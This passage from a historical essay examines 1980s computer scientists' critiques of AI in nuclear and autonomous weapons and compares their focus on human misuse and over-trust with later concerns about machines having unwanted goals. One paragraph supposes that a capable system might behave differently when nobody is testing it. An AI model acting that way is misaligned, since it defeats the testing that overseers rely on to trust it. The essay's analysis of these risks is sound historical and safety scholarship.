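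If this had been the main reason, the subject might have come up after the Cold War ended. CPSR's members spent 1989 to 1991 discussing what to do next. According to Finn and DuPont, the group's interests in these years were electronic voting, community networks, internet governance, privacy and working conditions, but not machines with unwanted goals.

In all those subjects, people or institutions use computers to do something to other people. CPSR had seen nuclear weapons the same way. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman ended their assessment by calling the arms race "a profoundly human political problem", which no weapon could solve, however intelligent. They attributed purposes to governments, not machines, so they would have seen the idea of a machine with bad purposes as a distraction from the people who had ordered the machine. This habit of thought, together with their sincere doubts about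 AI, best explains the omission because, unlike the fear of nuclear war, it lasted into the 1990s.

### Forerunners or rivals

Much supports the view that the critics were forerunners. They opposed handing irreversible decisions to machines that nobody understood, under pressure from a race, on the word of people who stood to profit. Their account of wrong specifications partly resembles Wiener's war game. People working on AI safety still use the critics' material. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, called human control over warfare "absolutely essential" to a safe transition to more powerful AI. The interview also covers Stanislav Petrov, who disbelieved the Soviet alarm of 1983 because he thought a real American attack would involve more than five missiles.

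But the critics' own view of the danger competes with the later one. They thought people would do the damage, by trusting weak machines and by building weapons that left no time to think. This view has defenders who know the weapons well. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* is an interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy under President Biden. Its introduction places the real risks less in killer drones than in "generals over-trusting their dashboards". Athanasiou had a more radical version, in which power passes from individuals to bureaucracies that speak through computers. Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), so the line between the two camps is not very sharp.

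Worries about malfunctions and worries about unwanted goals lead to different advice when a machine does well. Each time a targeting system passes a realistic test, an officer worried only about malfunctions has less reason to keep it out of service. An officer worried about unwanted goals learns that the system is more capable, but still doesn't know what it will do when nobody is testing it.

Jacky now keeps his writings from 1985 to 1987 on a page headed "Against artificial intelligence in weapons", which he last revised in May 2023. The heading is broader than some of the arguments under it. His book chapter appeared in a collection subtitled *Will They Work*, and in his 1987 post he wanted tests to answer that question. If the tests had gone well, he would have needed another reason to oppose the weapons. The heading also covers only AI in weapons, whereas the later worry was about AI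 in general. On the same page he still calls the predictions people made for AI in the 1980s "wide-eyed".
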